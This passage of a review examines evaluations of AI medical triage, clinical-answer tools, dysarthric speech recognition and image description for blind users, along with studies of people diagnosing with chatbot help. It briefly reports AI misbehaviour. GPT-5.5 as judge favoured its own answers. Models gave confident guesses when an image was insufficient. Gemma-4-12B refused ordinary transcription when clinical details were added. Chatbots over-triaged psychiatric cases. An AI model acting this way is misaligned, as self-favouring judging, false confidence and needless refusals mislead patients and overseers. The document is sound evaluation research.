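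| General models' result | 3.52 to 3.62 | Claude −2 points, Gemini −2, GPT −21 (accuracy) |
| OpenEvidence's result | 3.24 | +25 points (accuracy) |

Each kind of product did better on questions that doctors had chosen to ask that kind of product. The source of the questions probably matters, because doctors use the two kinds differently. Adam Rodman, a physician and a senior author on the o1 study, told Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, that he looks up a drug dose in OpenEvidence but takes a tricky case to a general model. A sample of OpenEvidence questions may therefore contain more of the questions that OpenEvidence answers well.

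The source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because both studies also used questions from HealthBench and their results still conflicted. The general models came out ahead in the *Nature Medicine* study, while OpenEvidence had a 14-point win difference on accuracy in the other.

The choice of judges could also have contributed to the disagreement between the two studies. OpenAI made HealthBench, and in the first draft of the *Nature Medicine* paper an OpenAI model graded the answers, including those of OpenAI's own GPT-5. A peer reviewer objected that this was circular. Vishwanath and colleagues replaced the grader with a panel of three AI models from different companies and added a test that used the clinicians' questions and human judges. The three models on the panel were the same ones being tested, so some circularity remained. Feng and colleagues found that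 GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers when it acted as judge. But favouritism by AI judges is probably not the main cause of the disagreement. All 12 human judges in the *Nature Medicine* study ranked the general models above the clinical tools, and the AI judges in the other study generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best.

Differences in presentation seem a more promising explanation. Vishwanath and colleagues typed questions into OpenEvidence's website, while Feng and colleagues got its answers through a direct software connection and displayed all systems' answers in identical formatting. In the first study, OpenEvidence scored only 2.84 for clarity, well below its overall score of 3.24. In the second, every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons.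 Physicians' accuracy ratings may therefore have partly reflected length. Someone could test these explanations by scoring the same answers with both methods, but Feng and colleagues could not because the NYU questions were not public.

Both sides also have interests at stake. OpenEvidence demanded that *Nature Medicine* retract the paper, alleging that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and published after the company refused. Eric Oermann, who led the work, told Spichak that the team stands by its results and disclosed its relevant interests. Researchers with no affiliation with OpenEvidence wrote the study that favoured it, and they fixed their analysis plan in advance. But OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians who served as judges. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half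 of the judges had OpenEvidence accounts, and its lead was smaller among those who didn't.

Neither result measures how often a doctor would get a wrong answer. A physician who prefers one of two answers may think both are correct but one is more complete, so a system could lead by 25 points even if both systems made very few errors. Vishwanath and colleagues asked their judges to flag harmful content and hallucinations, and found no significant differences between the systems. For a doctor deciding whether to switch tools, that finding is probably more relevant than a gap of 0.3 on a four-point scale. The MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, who was not involved in the *Nature Medicine* study, told Spichak that there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes.

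### The ChatGPT Health stress test

Patients also ask chatbots medical questions, and many want to know how soon they need care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later for their paper *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

The study used 30 scenarios, each written in two versions, one with symptoms alone and one that added findings such as blood results. Each of the 60 resulting vignettes was run under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced barriers to care, and whether the message contained a remark that might sway the judgement, such as false reassurance. In each of the 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor in the next few weeks,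 seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now.

It under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. It also recommended seeing a doctor to about 65% of the patients who could safely have stayed at home.

The widely reported 52% figure comes from only four of the 60 vignettes, the ones for which the emergency department was the single right answer. They covered two diagnoses, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Each was tested under 16 experimental conditions, giving 64 responses, of which 33 recommended care that was not urgent enough.

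| | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 32 | 28 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 (16%) |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection (added later) | 128 | 0 |

The researchers added the last row after a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies. Pooling all three rows would lower the rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies among its users, since the researchers picked the conditions and nobody knows what mix of emergencies users bring. The reviewer also pointed out that 960 responses are not 960 separate tests if most of the variations make no difference to the answer.

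Still, the failures are worrying. In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In the ketoacidosis cases it got wrong, it identified the condition but recommended treatment outside hospital. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that it identifies textbook emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is progressing. That fits the results, though two conditions are not much to generalise from.

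The swaying remarks had no significant effect on vignettes with one right answer. On borderline vignettes, the share of responses that moved to a different level of urgency rose from 3% to 13% with the remarks. Race and gender had no statistically significant effect. The researchers caution that this doesn't demonstrate equal treatment, because the data are also compatible with a large disadvantage for Black patients. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts triggered the crisis-line banner.

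### Answers in letters, in prose and in conversation

An OpenAI spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew that the test "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, OpenAI argued that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it so far. The objection to the method is fair, because the prompt required ChatGPT Health to pick one of four letters even if it would normally have asked a question first. But OpenAI gave no evidence in its reply that free conversation would have produced safer advice.

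Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure in consumer health AI*, reran the 60 vignettes on six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in their region, and they left out the 16 variations. They did vary the wording of the message and the form of the answer, with these results on the four emergency vignettes:

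| Message | Answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter | 17% |
| Original wording | Prose | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Prose | 50% |

So the more natural format looked worse, contrary to what OpenAI's objection would predict. But the advice was less alarming than the 50% figure. Every prose answer counted as a miss included advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours or sooner. Typical advice for the patient with ketoacidosis was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or no meter was available. Two AI judges converted this advice into one letter and, as instructed, ignored the conditional part. When the same models had to answer the same message with a letter themselves, they chose the emergency department for that patient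 every time.

The effect of the format also differs between models. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in none of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in all 25 runs in both formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had concluded from that experiment that natural conversation corrects triage errors, but withdrew the general claim after the larger replication. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) reports that multiple choice similarly helps some small open models and hurts others.

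Results for the asthma case with symptoms alone were poor in every format, so changing the question format does not fix them. Whether they show a weakness depends on the reference standard, and the physician who audited the replication did not accept that the emergency department was the only right answer for that patient. In the original study, three physicians agreed almost perfectly on the right levels of urgency (kappa 0.90), but they all used guidelines that one of them had compiled, which probably made agreement easier.

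None of these tests let the patient reply, even though 37% of the prose answers asked at least one question. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) comes closer by releasing the patient's information in stages and scoring the advice after each one. The right response may be to ask a question at an early stage and to send the patient to hospital at a later one. The study tested 11 models on 269 stages. Its main measure runs from 0 to 100, weights the four kinds of advice equally, and penalises both failing to give a kind of advice when it is right and giving it when it is wrong. The best score was 50 with no instructions and 63 with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 34% of the answers from instructed models did so.

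In one example from Hua and colleagues, a user wrote only that they felt dizzy. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice on lying down and drinking water, a long list of reasons to call an ambulance, and several possible causes, and asked its questions last. Fraile Navarro and colleagues would probably regard this as a defensible opening turn, and a calm reader might be able to follow it. Hua and colleagues count it as a failure because someone who is dizzy may not be able to work out what to do next. Their view seems more convincing for a tool aimed at ill people, although their reference standard is fairly weak because GPT-5.5 drafted the cases, and a doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee resolved the ones that needed human judgement.

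Simulated patients let researchers test a system over a full conversation. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes more than 5,000 turns in several languages between simulated users and ChatGPT, Claude or MedGemma (an open model tuned for medicine). The developers revised the prompts and scoring criteria after each round, which is a good way to find and fix failures but makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. Simulated users behave as their designers expect patients to, so experiments with real people are still necessary.

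Chatbots sometimes err towards too much care. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave each chatbot 112 psychiatric vignettes. The chatbots under-triaged only 5.5% of emergencies, and 97% of all their errors were to rate a case as too urgent. Erring this way is much safer for a person in crisis, but advice that sends nearly everyone to a clinic soon stops helping people decide. The chatbots correctly triaged only 20% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. They also reported high confidence in their answers for all 23 emergencies that they under-triaged, so their stated confidence gave no useful warning of these mistakes.

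The newest models named in these studies are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and newer ones had overtaken both by December 2026. The newer models probably score higher on many of the same cases, but they may not miss fewer emergencies. In the psychiatric study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall accuracy was 25 points higher than that of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its detection rate for emergencies was 3.6 points lower because it missed one more of the 28 cases.

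## Speech and image recognition tested on disabled people's recordings and photographs

Researchers test assistive tools much as they test diagnostic ones, by running them on stored material and scoring the output. But the material can be much closer to real use than a diagnostic vignette, which is somebody's idea of what a patient would write. A label reader, for example, can be tested on a blind man's crooked photograph of a soup tin, which is the kind of input it gets in use. These tests therefore come close to meeting the condition that test inputs resemble real ones, but they still leave out the user, who might repeat the sentence, retake the photograph or act on a wrong answer.

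### The Speech Accessibility Project challenges

Speech recognisers learn from recordings, and for years there were few public recordings of impaired speech. According to Zheng and colleagues, the largest English collection suitable for standard tests between 2008 and 2023 held 22 hours of speech from 16 people. Over that period the best error rates fell to a third of their earlier level for people with dysarthria and to a fifth for people without it, so the relative gap widened.

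The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois set out to collect far more speech. For a competition in 2025, it provided about 415 hours of recordings from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome, stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, which destroys the nerve cells that control movement). Teams could train their programs on recordings from 424 of these people. The organisers kept recordings from the other 100 on a private server as two test sets, so teams had to submit their programs for scoring. Scores on one set appeared on a public leaderboard, while the other set stayed hidden until the end and decided the ranking. The organisers also excluded from scoring any sentence that occurred in the training data.

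On the hidden test set, the baseline system, OpenAI's Whisper large-v2 without extra training, got 17.82% of words wrong. The best of the 22 teams, from Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan, got 8.11% wrong. Its leader told the Speech Accessibility Project that the team had "only tested a simple approach". They took Parakeet, a public speech recogniser from Nvidia, and trained it further on the project's recordings. Their system made about 60% fewer errors than the baseline on the public test and 54% fewer on the hidden one, so tuning to the public test can explain only a little of the gain.

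Because word error rate counts harmless and serious mistakes equally, the competition also used a semantic score, which combines three automatic measures. One estimates whether the transcript logically implies what the speaker said (weight 0.40), another compares the meanings of the words (0.28), and the third compares their sounds (0.32). The organisers chose the weights that best reproduced the ratings of six human readers. The winning system scored 88% and the baseline 76%, but these scores do not measure the percentage of messages a listener would understand.

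Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, found that two other semantic measures mostly duplicated word error rate, much as the competition's score did. They differed from it on some transcripts that conveyed part of the meaning despite many wrong words. Semantic scores therefore seem most useful for people with severe dysarthria, whose transcripts contain the most errors.

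A second challenge followed in 2026, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted it as one of 16 competitions. Its main measure is character error rate, which works like word error rate but counts letters, so a nearly correct word adds less to the error rate than a completely wrong one. The organisers say in their rules that they changed measures because character error rate agrees better with human judgements and is more sensitive to variations in pronunciation. The rules list no semantic score.

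Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) report in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* that their entry got 7.81% of characters wrong on the first test set, compared with 15.26% for the official baseline. The organisers had not released results for the second set when Nguyen and colleagues wrote in November. The entry's word error rate was 11.69%, which is hard to compare with the 8.11% of the year before because the speakers were very different. People with Parkinson's disease supplied about three quarters of the test speech in the first challenge but make up only 13 of the 193 test speakers in the second. In Nguyen and colleagues' own tests, people with cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke had higher error rates than people with Parkinson's disease or ALS.

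The second challenge also has a live transcription track, where delay counts as well as accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues' first live entry had a total delay of 8.6 seconds, the sum of the median time to show a stable first word and the median time to finish the text after the speaker stopped. Later entries had a total delay of about 0.9 seconds on ordinary processors, with about 8% of characters wrong. That is a substantial improvement for conversation, given how much caption users disliked long delays.

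### Results by severity

Speech therapists rated the intelligibility of the speakers in the first challenge on a scale from 1 to 7. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) shows that the ratings cluster heavily at level 1, the mildest, so an error rate averaged over these recordings mostly describes people whom a stranger could understand fairly easily.

Accuracy also appears to have varied widely between speakers. For people with Parkinson's disease, the winning system's mean error rate per person was 9.6%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Because error rates can't fall below zero, a spread that large means the system was more accurate than average for most people and much less accurate for a few.

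Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services in September 2025 on TORGO, an older collection of recordings from people with cerebral palsy or ALS. The lowest word error rate any service achieved was 0.9% for mild dysarthria, 18% for moderate and 52% for severe. The rate for mild dysarthria is as good as recognisers manage on typical speech. AssemblyAI, which did best on severe dysarthria, would have an overall error rate of about 27%, which is far from its rate for either the mild or the severe group.

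TORGO has only eight speakers with dysarthria, two of them mild, two moderate and four severe, so these figures are rough. Error rates also varied widely within the severe group. Averaged over all eight services, the rate was 49% for one man and 78% for another.

Nguyen and colleagues studied more people. They grouped 124 speakers who were not in the training data by how many characters Whisper got wrong, then measured how much fine-tuning improved a different recogniser, Parakeet. The table covers only sentences that did not occur in training.

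| Characters Whisper got wrong | People | Parakeet's error rate before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 5% to 15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 15% to 30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% |
| Everyone | 124 | 9.9% | 6.4% |

Fine-tuning reduced errors most for the people in the bottom group, both in percentage points and proportionally. But nearly a third of the characters in their transcripts were still wrong, and nobody has tested whether they could use such a transcript. The overall error rate of 6.4% largely obscures this because it counts every character equally, and the people who are hardest to understand contributed less text. Weighting each group by its number of people would raise the average to about 10%.

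Developers who look only at the average score can also choose the wrong system. Nguyen and colleagues tried several changes that made no difference overall but made recognition worse for slow or severely affected speakers.

### Telling the system about the speaker

General models that accept audio also accept written instructions, so a user could in principle tell a model that the speaker has Parkinson's disease, a breathy voice and imprecise consonants. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten models with 11,218 recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project. They gave each model the same audio alone, with the diagnosis, or with detailed ratings of the speaker's voice and articulation.

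With the extra information, four of the ten models hardly changed, five got worse and one improved a great deal. That one improved only because, without instructions, it had often described the audio instead of transcribing it. In further tests on two models, another person's diagnosis and ratings gave about the same results as the correct ones, and unrelated text of the same length worsened transcription almost as much. Extra transcription instructions of the same length did the least harm, so length alone was not the cause. Added text that was not an instruction seems to have worsened transcription whether or not it was accurate.

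When the prompt included clinical details, one model, Gemma-4-12B, refused to transcribe about 24% of recordings, up from 2.4% without them, and 52% of short commands to a digital assistant. It responded to the recorded commands as if they were requests to it, saying it could not fulfil them.

Fine-tuning worked much better, cutting the word error rate of another model, Voxtral, from 13.9% to 6.7% without any clinical information. Adding that information lowered it only to 6.6%. Moure and colleagues report a larger benefit on the hardest recordings, where more than 40% of words were wrong and clinical details lowered the error rate by about 12 points. Part of that benefit is probably a statistical effect, because a second system of equal quality will usually do better than the first on recordings chosen because the first did badly on them. Only 21 of the recordings came from people with severe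 impairment, so the study provides little evidence about that group. Other users probably lose no accuracy by not sharing their diagnosis.

### Training on one person's voice

Giving a speech recogniser recordings of the user's own voice seems to help more than giving it a description of that voice. Moure and colleagues cite a system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that receives a few examples of the same person's speech with each new recording. Its word error rate was about 5% on the first challenge's test data, while the winning system's rates were 6% and 8% on the two test sets. Nguyen and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which personalised recognisers outperformed human listeners on short phrases.

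How much a person gains depends on what they want to say. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on some recordings from 300 people and held back others:

- For a new person saying a new sentence, 6.4% of characters were wrong.
- For a person in the training data saying a new sentence, 5.0% were wrong.
- For a person repeating a sentence that they had recorded for training, 0.75% were wrong.

A man who records "turn on the bedroom light" a few times may therefore find that the model recognizes that command very reliably but isn't much better at transcribing a letter he dictates. The contrast was greatest for the 30 people in this group whose speech the model transcribed least accurately, with error rates of 6% on their own recorded sentences and 29% on new ones. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers picked the 30 by the same model's errors. The held-back recordings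 also came from the same sessions as the training ones, and a person's voice may be different on another day, particularly if they have a progressive disease such as ALS.

These results also show that a developer who reuses training sentences in a test could report less than half the error rate that users would get when they say something of their own. Even when the speaker was new, the error rate was only 2.6% on sentences that other people had recorded for training. Those sentences weren't simply easier, because before fine-tuning the same recogniser had done worse on them than on new ones.

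A fair test of a personal recogniser also needs to separate the difficulty of the speech from the difficulty of the task. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026), a study of one Czech speaker with dysarthria and a breathing tube in the neck, is sensibly designed for this. It covers scripted and spontaneous speech, runs an ordinary recogniser on unimpaired speech in the same situations, and checks how much of the speaker's speech Czech listeners understand. A recogniser that misses a third of the words may be quite useful if listeners miss half.

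### Product photographs taken by blind people

The closest equivalent to the speech challenges in image recognition is a study of household products, *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026). It began with a survey of 86 blind and low-vision Americans who already used AI to describe images. About two thirds relied mostly or entirely on AI, without human help, to read food labels, and 45% did so for medication labels, even though several tools warn against it. Two thirds of those who answered said taking a good photograph was the hardest part. Only six of the 86 were very or extremely confident they would know why a photograph had failed.

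The researchers then tested four models on 1,859 photographs that blind people had taken. A description counted as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety, so "a can of beans" was not enough for Great Value light red kidney beans. They checked all 7,436 descriptions by hand, because a description can get a high automatic score even if it names the wrong flavour.

| Problem with the photograph | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
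|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98% | 96% | 86% | 87% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89% | 87% | 71% | 35% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 84% | 76% | 56% | 50% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78% | 79% | 50% | 52% |
| Two or more problems | 670 | 69% | 67% | 36% | 28% |

On all the flawed photographs together, GPT-4.1 was right 75% of the time. Put as errors, it failed on 1.5% of the clean photographs and 25% of the flawed ones, about 17 times as often. Across the four models, blur reduced the odds of a correct answer by 88%, bad framing by 84% and rotation by 80%. (Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. For GPT-4.1, they were about 65 to 1 on clean photographs and under 4 to 1 on those that were only blurred.)

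Some of the wrong answers were specific and believable. Gemini described a blurred can of kidney beans as Dole sliced strawberries in syrup and mentioned the blue logo. GPT-4.1 called a badly framed pack of Sprite Zero "Dr Pepper Zero".

The overall score depends heavily on how many of the photographs are flawed. GPT-4.1 got 84% right across the whole collection, but it would have scored about 96% if nine in ten photographs had been free of flaws. Someone who has shaky hands, or who has been blind from birth and never learned how a camera frames a scene, might take mostly flawed photographs and get a wrong or incomplete answer a quarter of the time or more.

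Even the 75% figure excludes the worst photographs. The researchers used only pictures that at least three of five sighted workers could describe, and dropped those in which they couldn't identify the product themselves. They needed a reference standard, but blind people also take unrecognisable pictures. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 265 photographs of medicine packages taken by blind people, of which only 46% were legible. But users can try again, and most of those surveyed said they usually took two or three photographs. The share of products that people eventually identify could therefore be higher or lower than 75%.

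Curved surfaces, which older reading aids could not handle, made little difference here. GPT-4.1 identified 99% of products with rounded labels in clean photographs. But naming a product is much easier than reading its instructions, and the researchers could not reliably score expiry dates or ingredient lists. Newer models will probably do better on the flawed photographs, since sighted people could identify every product in the collection.

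### Other languages and Braille

Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) surveyed 106 people with visual impairments, who complained most about inaccurate answers, before choosing the tests for *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*. The researchers tested 12 freely available models on tasks that included describing blind people's photographs, answering questions about those photographs and reading Braille.

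PaliGemma scored highest on English questions about the photographs, at 76%. It had been trained on material from the same source, which probably helped. When the researchers translated 500 of the questions into 34 other languages, its score fell to 17%, the lowest of any model, partly because it often replied in English. Qwen2-VL came fourth in English with 62% but first in the other languages with 45%. A Greek speaker who chose a model by its English score could therefore end up with the one that scored lowest outside English.

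Only one of eight models, Qwen2-VL, could read Braille to any useful extent. It scored 74 out of 100 on a measure of how closely its text matched the original, and the others scored about 10 or less. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 on Braille raised its score from about 9 to 85, and most of the improvement came from the first 30,000 examples. As with impaired speech, the main obstacle seems to have been a lack of training material. The Braille pages were computer-generated images with added flaws, so photographs of real embossed dots, which show up only as light and shadow, may be harder to read.

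### Asking the same question 100 times

Most tests include each question only once, so they can't show whether a tool would give the same answer again. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance*, asked six models about each scene 100 times. In one task, the models had to count the chairs in a picture, a simple test of whether they could detect obstacles.

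GPT-4o always counted the chairs correctly when there were one to three, and did so at least 77% of the time when there were more. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the right number only 7% and 14% of the time for two scenes with three chairs, and its answers varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right every time for some scenes, including one with six chairs, and wrong every time for others, in which three or five chairs were arranged unevenly.

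A blind person who doubts an answer might ask again and trust the answer if it stays the same. Asking again would have exposed many of Gemini's mistakes but none of Claude's in those scenes. A photograph from a different angle would probably be a better check, because Claude's failures depended on how the chairs were arranged.

The models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current products. The researchers also staged the scenes and used a fixed camera. This made it easier to find the cause of an error, but the pictures lacked the blur and bad framing of a blind pedestrian's own. The method is still worth copying, since a navigation aid that is right 99% of the time on every scene is much safer than one that always misses the same kind of obstacle.

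### Answering when the image is insufficient

Karamolegkou and colleagues included questions in their video test for which the right answer is that the video does not show enough. In one example, the user asks what a parcel says, and the model answered "Amazon" even though the video doesn't show the writing clearly enough to tell.

In *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026), Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen, one of the researchers, explained that the models produce the most likely response whether or not they have enough information, and that a guess sounds the same as an actual reading of the image. He said that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers". A guess of "Amazon" will often be right, which makes the guessing harder to notice.

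Ordinary accuracy scores give developers little reason to fix this. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 flawed photographs right. Its developers then train it to say "I can't tell" when it is unsure, and it does so for 20 of the photographs it used to get wrong and 10 it used to get right. It now gives 65 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Its accuracy over all 100 photographs has dropped from 75% to 65%, but the share of its answers that are right has risen from 75% to 93%. The second version is clearly better for pill bottles, though some users might prefer the first for soup tins.

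The product-photo study has this limitation too. The researchers counted a description as incorrect whether it left out the brand or named the wrong one, and they instructed the models to avoid vague language. Both choices make sense for people who need details, but as a result the scores can't show how often a model would otherwise have expressed uncertainty.

A better test would report how often the tool answers correctly, answers wrongly, and declines to answer. Declining is more useful if the tool explains what to do next. One person in the survey by Garg and colleagues complained that developers think it is enough to report a bad photograph, when "you have to tell someone how to fix it".

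## Experiments in which people diagnose with a chatbot's help

In several experiments, researchers have given people a written case, let them consult a chatbot, and scored the conclusion they reached. Unlike tests on stored cases and photographs, these experiments include a person who has to act on the answer. They measure diagnostic thinking, which is level 3 on Fryback and Thornbury's scale. They still differ from real use because someone who reads about chest pain doesn't feel the pain or the fear that comes with it.

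### The Oxford experiment

The University of Oxford experiment with real people that Salisbury cited is reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten scenarios. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung and bleeding around the brain. Each scenario also included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered, as a real patient would.

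Participants first chose the level of care they needed, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the right choice for each. Participants then named the medical conditions that had influenced their decision. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario, and an answer counted as correct if it included any one of them.

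One group used OpenAI's GPT-4o, another used Meta's Llama 3 and a third used Cohere's Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while participants who used the same models did so in less than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, compared with less than 44.2% for participants who used them.

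Chatbot users did worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions, although the paper's summary describes their results for both conditions and level of care as no better than the control group's. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, and a little under half of its answers included one. It was also more likely to name the dangerous conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care, and all of them tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

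On their project page, Bean and colleagues say that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement. The experiment supports searching better than it supports relying on one's own judgement, because no group had to manage without any help, and searching may have helped the control group. In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) had 5,000 American adults judge written cases before and after an internet search. Diagnosis improved slightly after the search, but triage did not.

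### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues also checked the models' responses during the conversations, so we can tell how much went wrong before the model answered and how much went wrong afterwards.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | |
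| Relevant conditions per participant's answer (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |

On average, then, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 of 100 cases when they had the full text, and in about 69 of 100 conversations. Fewer than 35 of 100 participants' final answers included one. The larger loss came after the model had already mentioned something relevant. (Part of the gap may be due to the scoring, since one match was enough and a long list has more chances of a match. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average.)

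The researchers read 30 of the transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. Several participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else.

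The models also made mistakes. In two conversations they began with a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. In another two they focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model gave a person in Britain an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

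Participants then had to decide which suggestions to believe. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. In participants' final answers, 39% of the conditions were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. The models offered about two wrong conditions for each right one, and a person without medical training had little basis for choosing between them, so it would be unfair to say that participants ignored good advice. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

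In a German experiment, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the researchers avoided the first problem, incomplete messages, by typing the whole case into ChatGPT themselves. They showed the reply to 299 people without medical training, while another 301 people saw the result from Ada, a symptom-checking app. The cases were real patients' descriptions of their own symptoms. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, both before and after seeing the advice.

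ChatGPT's advice made no difference to overall accuracy, which was 54.8% before and 54.2% after. Ada's advice raised it from 53.2% to 64.5%. The two tools differed most on cases that people could safely treat at home. Participants recognised 13% of these before seeing Ada's result and 37% after, but with ChatGPT the share fell from 16% to 8%. Most people who changed their minds after reading ChatGPT's reply chose more urgent care.

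Interviews with 24 other people suggest some reasons. One person had been fairly sure a case wasn't urgent, but felt confused when ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. Another said the reply read like a general guide and took little account of the details in the question. People liked that Ada gave numbers with its suggestions, such as how many people in 100 with these symptoms have a given condition. So even if a chatbot has all the facts, its reply may not help someone decide what to do.

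### Why simulated patients did not predict the result

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and many developers use simulated patients instead. Bean and colleagues tested whether simulated patients would have revealed the problems they found with real people. They gave GPT-4o the same scenarios and told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge who writes short messages in everyday language. It then consulted each of the three models and answered the same two questions.

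The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, much better than the human participants. Their scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios people found hard. When the simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a scenario, people scored only two to three points higher on level of care, compared with the 10 points expected if the simulation had predicted human results perfectly. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two sets of scores.

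The main reason is probably that the simulated patients were too alike. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Real people differ in which symptoms they leave out, what they ask and which answers they doubt. A prompt also can't make GPT-4o forget its medical knowledge, so it may mention the symptoms that matter and recognise a good suggestion. The simulated patients' level-of-care score was within about a point of what the models achieved alone. Developers could give simulated patients more varied instructions, but they would need results from real people to know whether the variety was realistic.

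Scores on exam questions were no better at predicting how well people did when using the models. The researchers tested the models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same illnesses, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where its human users scored below 20%.

### Physicians and medical students

Research on doctors first drew attention to the gap between how well a model diagnoses alone and how well a person diagnoses with its help. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians written cases. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 74% for physicians using their usual references. Physicians who could also use GPT-4 did not do significantly better than those who couldn't. One proposed explanation was that they lacked practice in prompting it.

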